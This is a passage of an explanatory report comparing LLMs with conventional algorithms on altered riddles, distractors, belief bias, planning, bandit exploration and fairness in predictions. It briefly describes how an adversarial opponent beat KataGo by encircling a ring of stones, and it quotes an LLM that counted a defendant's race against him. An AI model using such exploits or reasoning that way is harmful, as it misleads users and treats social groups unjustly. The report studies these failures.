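| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a plain question as a trick question. Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the question needed a trick, even if expecting one is defensible because someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually has one in mind. Their scoring also accepted inventive answers that fit, such as that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

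The conditions somewhat favoured people, who had unlimited time and could write more than one sentence of explanation, while the models were limited to one. But memorisation also appears to have contributed to the models' errors. When the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest, the models reproduced some riddles almost word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

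Models that have memorized a riddle don't always get the altered version wrong. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles nearly word for word, yet Gemini got 86% of the altered ones right and Opus only 35%. The best models of 2025 did far better on altered puzzles than GPT-4o, and one model from 2026 has largely overcome the problem with riddles, but its close competitors had not. Avena and colleagues also included a version of the Monty Hall problem, the game show puzzle in which a contestant should switch doors, altered so that staying was right. Several models from early 2026 still recommended switching. The lowest scores on the study's disguised problems came from models that weren't reasoning step by step.

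### Details that have nothing to do with the answer

Irrelevant details can also mislead a model when the puzzle isn't famous. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 20 rolls, her sister's bakery sells 30% of its rolls before noon, and the question is how many rolls the baker makes. The answer is 240, but a model that uses every number might subtract 30% and answer 168. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) cites an early test of this, in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems and accuracy fell substantially.

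Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested the same idea on more advanced material, using 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics. The added passages had a median length of 37 words and looked relevant but did not change the answers. Each of 38 models answered every version five times. The passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the models, by as much as 27.3 points, and barely changed for the other.

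These problems depend on an early judgement, such as whether a spending limit affects the best choice. An irrelevant passage can lead the model to get that judgement wrong before it does any arithmetic, and the rest of the solution then follows from the mistake. Answers were about as coherent when the passage was included as when it was left out, so a reader who only checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning will not catch the error.

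Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection:

| Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The three groups' losses in percentage points are too similar to tell apart statistically. As a share of starting accuracy (last column), models that reason by default lost about a sixth of their correct answers, while models without a reasoning mode lost nearly a third. The groups contain different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the loss from the passage.

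Longer distractions can reduce accuracy further. In another experiment by Malek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of a set of arithmetic stories that mentioned four irrelevant people, and 25% after the researchers mixed in 60 irrelevant sentences. The accuracy of o1 fell from 40% to 25%.

### Believable conclusions from invalid arguments

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The standard for judging arguments is clear, because an argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument "all flowers need water, all roses need water, so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that all dogs are cats, because all cats are animals and all dogs are animals.

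*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much their accuracy differed between cases where logic and common sense agreed and cases where they conflicted. The gap was under 2 percentage points in the best models and reached 46.9 points in the weaker ones, so the strongest LLMs show almost none of this bias on short arguments.

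A 2026 competition, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, penalised the bias heavily. Its organisers used 960 arguments and the formula

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where the content effect measures how far believability sways the verdicts. With 95% accuracy, a system scores 95 if its content effect is 0 and only 56 if it is 1. The *FregeLogic* paper also cites evidence of how the bias arises inside a network. The parts that work out whether a conclusion follows also receive signals from other parts that encode beliefs about the world.

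### Similar inconsistencies in people

People also reason unevenly about problems with the same structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 LLMs, 42 of them with public weights. In one, Ali turns on a stove with soup on it, and the participant has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models usually got this right, but they often made mistakes when the soup was on the table, where it should cool.

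People averaged 71% correct. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled theirs, averaged 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 90% and 87%, and their answers were less like people's. The resemblance is therefore strongest in models that make many errors.

When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when that one noun was changed to stew. Random guessing would give 50%, so carelessness can't explain the result. Perhaps people assume that anyone who turns on a stove near a stew intends to heat it, which would be a sensible guess about an unstated fact. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

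Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a scenario and others to its structure, such as whether something was north or south. Switching off the object heads reduced the models' resemblance to people much more than switching off the structure heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence for people is indirect, because researchers can't switch off parts of the human brain in the same way.

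### How a model can prove theorems and fail riddles

AI models proved major open theorems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

Such ability can coexist with errors on altered riddles for several reasons. An open problem has no famous solution that a model could recall by mistake. Mathematicians also state their problems precisely, so the model doesn't have to guess whether the question contains a trick. And a proof can come from many attempts if a checker rejects the faulty ones. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

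1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A theorem shows what a system can do at its best, while the puzzle tests measure how often it makes mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about infertile rabbits gets a single answer that no checker has verified. The models in the riddle study are also older than the ones that produced these proofs, and the newest models may do better on riddles.

### Planners and theorem provers

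A planner needs a formal description of its problem, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For a delivery problem, the description lists the trucks, packages and cities, defines driving as moving a truck between connected cities, and specifies the goal. The planner treats the names as arbitrary labels, so replacing every "truck" with the same string of random letters does not change the plan.

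LLMs used to do much worse at planning when researchers disguised the names in a problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models drop to almost zero on a block-stacking test with disguised names, but that reasoning models keep much of their performance. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave planners and LLMs the same 360 newly generated PDDL tasks from eight domains. The LLMs had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The researchers have since extended the comparison to models from 2026.

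| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best LLM solved slightly more tasks than the best planner with normal names and slightly fewer with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks with random names than with normal ones, so its results vary by a few tasks in either direction. The effect of random names is much clearer than the gap between the best LLM and planner. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with random names and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

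Recall explains little of Gemini's success with random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, such as a puzzle about pushing boxes, from their structure. But it never recognised the other four, and in those it failed only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with normal names.

Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners needed far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core, usually for a few seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. LLMs can also return invalid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check each one.

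Wording doesn't affect theorem provers and logic solvers, for the same reason it doesn't affect planners. In the argument about roses, a prover receives only the statements that all A are B and all C are B, and it can't conclude from them that all C are A. Reordering the statements may change how long a solver takes, but not which answers are correct. By contrast, *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the statements of a logical problem significantly lowered reasoning models' accuracy.

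The weak point of these programs is that someone must first formalise the problem. If someone formalises the rabbit puzzle from memory and leaves out the infertility, a program will calculate 144 pairs. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. An LLM can do the formalising, but it can also misread the problem. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All were over 92% correct, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%, so even with the best translator, about one goal in 25 would reach the planner in the wrong form. The models only had to translate the goals, which is easier than formalising a whole problem.

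### Shortcuts in image and Go networks

Older neural networks also relied on cues that usually work but fail in unusual cases. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier at the time. Fur or skin is often enough to identify an animal in a photograph, so training did little to make the network learn shapes.

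Such a picture has no single correct label, so choosing the texture isn't an error in itself, but relying on texture is a weakness when an object's texture changes. After the researchers retrained the network on images repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, it chose the shape 81% of the time. ViT-22B, a much larger Google network from 2023, reached 87%, so the bias has shrunk considerably but not disappeared.

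Some LLMs that read images make an error closer to the one on altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues describe work by Tomer Ullman, who showed such models pictures that resemble famous optical illusions but are not illusions. In one of the original illusions, two equal lines appear to differ in length. Ullman drew lines that really did differ, and the models still reported an illusion.

The Go program KataGo is a closer parallel to a model that proves theorems but fails riddles. It plays better than any person, yet in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though the opponent lost to amateurs. The opponent won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help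 during the games.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such attacks. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues reported that a newly trained opponent still beat the updated program 91% of the time. KataGo searches ahead, as a planner does, but Go has too many positions to search them all. KataGo therefore uses its neural network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions, so a weakness in the network can also cause errors in the search.

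## Exploration under uncertainty, compared with bandit algorithms

The rules of Go are known, so KataGo can examine where a move leads before playing it. In many other problems, the only way to find out how good an option is is by trying it. A news site with five headlines for one story doesn't know which readers prefer, and it loses clicks whenever it tests a weak one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts.

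In each round, the player picks one option and sees the reward from that option only. Repeating the option with the best record (exploitation) earns money now, while trying an option with a short record (exploration) may reveal a better one. Consistent preferences aren't enough to decide between the two, because the player doesn't yet know what the options are worth.

### Regret and suffix failure

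The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward a player can expect to lose by not choosing the best option every time:

regret = rounds × average reward of the best option − sum of the average rewards of the options chosen

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-button problem that later studies have reused. One button gives 1 point 60% of the time, and each of the other four does so 40% of the time. Pressing a wrong button therefore earns 0.2 fewer points on average than pressing the best one. Someone who presses buttons at random for 100 rounds will press a wrong one about 80 times, for a regret (total expected shortfall) of about 16 points.

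A player who has given up on the best button can still get lucky over a short run, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also count suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure from a given round if the player never presses the best button from that round to the end. Researchers usually start counting at the halfway point. More rounds can't fix such a failure, because a player who never presses the best button can't learn that it is the best.

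### Three rules for choosing

A greedy player tries each option once and from then on always picks the one with the highest average so far. In the five-button problem, the best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time. At least one of the other four pays on its first press 87% of the time. When both happen, the greedy player never returns to the best button, because its average is stuck at zero and the average of a button that has paid once can't fall back to zero. The chance of this is

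0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 35%

Bad luck in later rounds raises this figure. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, 48% of greedy runs ended in a suffix failure.

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus for options with a short record. The version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used picks the option with the highest index:

index = average reward so far + √(1 / number of trials)

Suppose one option has given a reward in 3 of 5 trials and another in 1 of 2. The first has an average of 0.6 and an index of 0.6 + √(1/5) = 1.05. The second has an average of 0.5 and an index of 0.5 + √(1/2) = 1.21. UCB tries the second option, while a greedy player repeats the first. If the second option then gives no reward, its index drops to 0.33 + √(1/3) = 0.91 and UCB goes back to the first. The standard version replaces the 1 under the root with a term that grows slowly with the total number of rounds,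 so the bonus of an unchosen option keeps rising until UCB tries it again.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's true average, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. If every average from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the two records above give the second option a 40% chance of being picked. As the records grow, the distributions narrow and the algorithm picks the better option nearly every time.

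The regret of Thompson sampling and standard UCB grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, while the regret of a greedy algorithm grows linearly because some of its runs never stop choosing an inferior option.

### The one prompt that worked for GPT-4

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the five-button problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their 32 prompt designs varied the story, whether the prompt included a hint to explore, whether it gave past results in full or as averages, whether the model reasoned before answering, and whether it named one button or gave a probability for each. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they tested it on only ten representative set-ups, with ten runs of 100 rounds each. The last column below is five times the share of rounds that went to the least-used button, so a value of 1 means all five were used equally.

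| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, summary added | 60% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, hint added | 70% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reinforced request to reason | 0% | 0.33 |

Only the last set-up succeeded. In the two that asked for probabilities, the model avoided suffix failures by spreading its choices almost evenly to the end, which also reduces reward. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt. In a longer test of the successful set-up, with 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of runs. The rate was 12% when it had to read the raw list of results, so part of the success was due to the program that calculated the averages.

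Rewards alone would not have revealed the failure to explore. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, because chance has a large effect on the median of only ten runs. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of its runs had a suffix failure, and its reward was much lower than the algorithms'. GPT-4 did well with most prompts on an easier problem, in which one of four buttons gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Greedy choice also does well on that problem, so a good score on an easy bandit is weak evidence that a model explores.

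### People, models and algorithms on the same bandits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on two bandit experiments that already had human results. In the first, 45 people had chosen between two options with fixed average rewards for ten rounds at a time. People picked the option with the better record 89% of the time, UCB 91%, Thompson sampling 88%, and the models between 84% and 96%. Regret differed by about one poor choice, and ten rounds leave little room for a larger gap. When the researchers extended the task to 300 rounds for the models, those using advanced reasoning came close to UCB.

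The second experiment had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. The 31 people had the lowest regret. Reasoning substantially reduced the models' regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the algorithms. The experiment is a poor test of the algorithms, though, because all three are designed for averages that stay fixed. The study didn't include any of the versions designed for drifting rewards, which give old results less weight.

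Zhang and colleagues also estimated why each player explored. They fitted a formula in which an option's appeal is

appeal = estimated average + φ × uncertainty about it + ρ if it was the last choice

A positive φ means that the player seeks out options because they are uncertain, as UCB does. The researchers separately measured how erratically a player chooses, which is another way to explore. On the two-option task, reasoning generally raised φ and made choices less erratic, and o3-mini's φ was higher than the human value. Reasoning also lowered regret on the drifting task, but the models still showed almost no deliberate exploration of uncertain options, so the improvement must have come largely from better use of what they had already seen.

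### Newer reasoning models

GPT-5 also tends to settle on one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt listed each helper's record and warned that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, the bandit algorithm UCB mostly favoured the better helper while still trying the other. The LLMs usually gave nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

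With such similar helpers, some wrong choices are unavoidable. Even a player who tried each helper 25 times would see the worse one ahead in about a fifth of runs, and a player who relied on the worse one throughout would get only five fewer answers right. Qwen's behaviour with less similar helpers is stronger evidence of a fault, because it often gave nearly every question to a helper who was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time.

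*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing, and then names the biased one. The best possible strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people averaged about 61%, and the best LLMs, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

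The researchers then calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had gathered. Any gap between that rate and 67.8% is due to poor sampling, and the rest of the player's shortfall is due to poor inference. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Every LLM lost more through sampling than people did. The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be biased, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning spread its presses across the buttons almost regardless of the evidence. This is a different fault from a suffix failure.

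LLMs show similar weaknesses on tasks with more steps. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that programs with a simple explore-then-exploit strategy beat the LLMs on all of its interactive tasks. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview explored too little in 38 of 47 failed runs. That count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model explores well. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may explore better.

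### When options have names

A bandit algorithm receives only rewards, but an LLM also reads the options' names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose among three fields that always yielded 75, 50 and 25. They labelled the fields with random characters, with their true ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

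| Player | Random labels | True ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, Gemini and Qwen matched UCB. With true ranks, Qwen and OLMo easily beat UCB because they went straight to the best field. When the ranks were swapped, both models kept choosing the worst field. Gemini mostly ignored the labels in this task, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the items' names suggested the wrong choice for the customer.

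Whether this is a bias depends on what the player may assume about the labels, as with anchors. Bandit theory treats names as irrelevant, but outside an experiment, a field called "Highest" probably does yield the most. A model that harvests 25 from it has no evidence against the label until it tries another field. It would have lost very little by trying one, though, since a single harvest reveals a field's yield exactly. Warning models that labels might be misleading usually lowered regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when they weren't.

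Subtracting 100 from every yield to make the rewards negative led the models to explore much more, although it leaves UCB's ranking of the fields unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from their training text what size of reward to expect. The study used ten runs per condition, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

### Training a model on bandits

A model trained to explore may still play greedily, but in a way that is harder to detect. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on bandits with five options. They trained one version on worked examples of UCB's calculations, rewarded a second whenever its choice matched UCB's, and gave a third a larger reward the closer its choice came to the best option. Each version then played 64 runs of 300 rounds.

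| Player | Average reward | Best option chosen | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Rewarded for good choices | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training lowered regret to about the level of the bandit algorithms, and the version rewarded for matching UCB chose the best option more often than UCB did. But in six runs, that version never chose the best option in the second half, compared with three runs for UCB and none for the untrained model. The difference between six and three could easily be chance, but the increase from none to six is less likely to be.

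The written reasoning of the model rewarded for matching UCB shows how it went wrong. Standard UCB multiplies a constant by √(ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the option has been tried. In 98% of its responses, the model used √(ln(n + 1) / n) instead. For an option tried twice, the correct term rises from 1.52 in round 100 to 1.69 in round 300. The model's version stays at 0.74, so an option that starts badly may never be tried again.

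Chen and colleagues attribute this to UCB nearly always picking the option with the best average once its bonuses have shrunk. A model rewarded for imitating UCB can then get most of the reward by being greedy, and the few rounds in which UCB explores have little influence on the model's training.

### DORA Explorer

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to make a model vary its choices. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the five-button problem over 500 rounds. Their own method, DORA, needs no training. The model lists candidate actions, and a program scores each one by how probable the model finds its words and how evenly that probability is spread over them. The program then picks an action at random with

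probability proportional to exp(λ × score)

At λ = 0, the program is equally likely to choose any candidate action. It raises λ to 40 over the run, so it goes from choosing nearly at random to nearly always choosing the top-scoring action.

| Player | Regret | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
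| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |

Pressing buttons at random would give a regret of 80, so Llama did worse than chance at the two lower temperatures. At temperature 0, it chose the best button in exactly 10% of all rounds and had suffix failures in 90% of runs, as would happen if it picked one button at the start of each run and kept pressing it. DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but its advantage over temperature 1.5 is based on only 20 runs. The researchers also set the schedule for λ in advance, so the schedule, rather than the model, determined when exploration stopped. DORA needs the probabilities of the model's words, which most commercial models don't provide.

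### What the comparison with algorithms measures

The algorithms have an advantage in these tests because statisticians designed them for this problem and they work directly with counts and averages. An LLM has to recognise the problem in a text, do the arithmetic and answer in the right format. Gurjar and colleagues added 0.2 to its regret for every invalid answer. For this reason, they treat UCB and Thompson sampling as upper bounds.

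An LLM could also call UCB as a tool. Choi and colleagues tested how much this helps Qwen2.5-7B choose between two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who does what | Runs locked in to the worse helper | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chooses from the records | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen gets the UCB formula and calculates | 23.3% | 13.5 |
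| A calculator gives Qwen the UCB scores | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB chooses | 0% | 9.8 |

Regret over fifty rounds with this gap can be at most 10 points by the usual definition, so the reported figures must come from longer runs or another scale, but their order is clear. Giving Qwen the formula eliminated about half of the lock-ins, and giving it the scores eliminated the rest. Qwen could follow a sound strategy when it had the scores, but couldn't reliably compute them. A stronger model might manage the arithmetic, but this test covered only one small model.

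An LLM with a calculator might therefore still explore well, but the gap between LLMs and algorithms does show a risk when nobody has set one up. An agent choosing among suppliers or ways to fix a program faces a bandit problem that no one has labelled as such, and it may drop a good option after one bad result.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that every LLM tested was worse than a simple linear regression at using past results to pick the best option. But the LLMs helped when there were very many possible options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates to try. Bandit algorithms can't generate options, so a news site could use an LLM to write five headlines and a bandit algorithm to decide which one each reader sees.

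## Unequal treatment of social groups in predictions about people

A bandit algorithm learns what an option is worth by choosing it. A lender can't learn that way about applicants it turns down, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. Lenders, employers and courts therefore rely on predictions from past cases. These predictions can be less accurate or less favourable for one social group than for another.

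### From a record to a prediction

Like the credit-scoring formula, any statistical classifier gets its weights from past cases. If those cases reflect unequal treatment, the classifier can reproduce it, even when the only clue to a person's group is their address. Arrest records, for example, depend partly on where the police patrol. If the data include few cases from one group, the weights will mostly fit the other groups.

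An LLM receives the same record as text, such as "income is 42,000, sex is female, missed payments is 1". Unless the prompt includes past cases, the LLM relies on the associations it learned in training for those words, including the words for sex and race. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two answers about whether the same young defendant would reoffend. One called race a neutral factor and predicted a low risk, while the other counted his being young and Black against him and predicted a high risk.

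### Two measures and why they conflict

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 48 | 28 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 12 | 12 |

The statistical parity difference compares the shares of all applicants who get a loan:

|60/100 − 40/100| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points

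The equal opportunity difference compares only the applicants who would repay:

|48/60 − 28/40| = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A value of zero on either measure means equal treatment. Both measures are absolute values, so they show the size of a gap but not which group it favours.

A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Its equal opportunity difference would be zero, but its statistical parity difference would still be 20 points. To approve 50 people from each group, the lender would have to reject ten people in group A who would repay and approve ten in group B who would not. The statistical parity difference would then be zero, but the equal opportunity difference would be 17 points. Which system is less biased depends on the measure, and one can't determine by arithmetic which measure is right.

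Both measures also leave out what happens after a rejection. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that a lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still make it harder for one group's rejected applicants to qualify later. For example, rejected applicants in one group might need to earn $2,000 more a year, while those in the other might need $10,000 more.

### COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting tool

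The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

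Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 30 of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 who don't reoffend. In the second, it flags 18 correctly and 12 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 17% of the 70 who don't. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect predictor can't make all three rates equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

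Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on past résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned it.

Newer classifiers can also produce disparities between groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports them in all four classifiers tested on US mortgage data, including a logistic regression (a weighted formula like the credit score described earlier), a tree-based model and a neural network. The disparity remained after the researchers removed the most influential variable.

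### Classifiers and LLMs on the same records

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested classifiers and LLMs on three sets of real records. The tasks were to predict whether each of 48,842 people earned over $50,000, whether each of 6,172 defendants would reoffend, and whether each of 30,000 credit customers would default. They measured gaps between sexes in all three sets, between races in the first two, and between age groups in the third.

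Researchers tested eight methods of reducing bias on four types of classifier and eight other methods on GPT-4o-mini. Most of the methods for GPT-4o-mini changed which 16 solved examples the prompt contained. Averaged over these methods, the classifiers' statistical parity difference was 48.3% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, and their equal opportunity difference was 59.6% smaller. A third measure, which also counts errors in favour of a group, was 51.6% smaller. The classifiers' accuracy was 11.1% higher.

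Much of this advantage comes from one task, predicting reoffending, with groups compared by race. Without it, the classifiers' gaps would be about 29% to 35% smaller, depending on the measure. The averages also reflect both each system's bias and how well attempts to reduce it worked, so the table gives the gaps, in percentage points, without any such attempt. "Trained" means that the researchers also fine-tuned the LLM on the training records, which adjusts its weights to fit them.

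| Task | Parity gap: classifiers | Parity gap: GPT-4o-mini | Parity gap: GPT-4o-mini, trained | Opportunity gap: classifiers | Opportunity gap: GPT-4o-mini | Opportunity gap: GPT-4o-mini, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 18.1 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| Income, by race | 9.8 | 21.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 16.1 | 5.9 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 28.4 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 14.9 | 19.9 |
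| Reoffending, by race | 28.7 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 23.6 | 77.8 | 61.8 |
| Credit, by sex | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Credit, by age | 5.3 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Without training on the records, GPT-4o-mini had larger gaps than the classifiers on four of the six tasks and smaller ones on two. Its worst result was the gap between racial groups in predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, its predictions were correct 77.8 percentage points more often for one racial group than for the other. Its accuracy on that task was 64.3%, close to the classifiers' 64.6%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the gap.

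Stronger LLMs did not close the gap. When predicting income, GPT-5 without examples was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (83.3% against 76.8%). Its statistical parity difference between the sexes was the same, but its equal opportunity difference was higher, at 31.6 points. The researchers also tested four stronger models with the bias-reducing methods, and classifiers did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and accuracy.

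These comparisons favour the classifiers in one respect, because the classifiers learned from 80% of the records while the LLMs saw at most 16 examples. Fine-tuning removes that advantage, and after it GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the average classifier on every task and had a smaller equal opportunity difference on five of the six. The exception was predicting reoffending, where its equal opportunity difference by race remained much larger than the classifiers'. This may be particular to GPT-4o-mini, since the smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a difference of 11.7 points there after the same training, about half the classifiers' 23.6.

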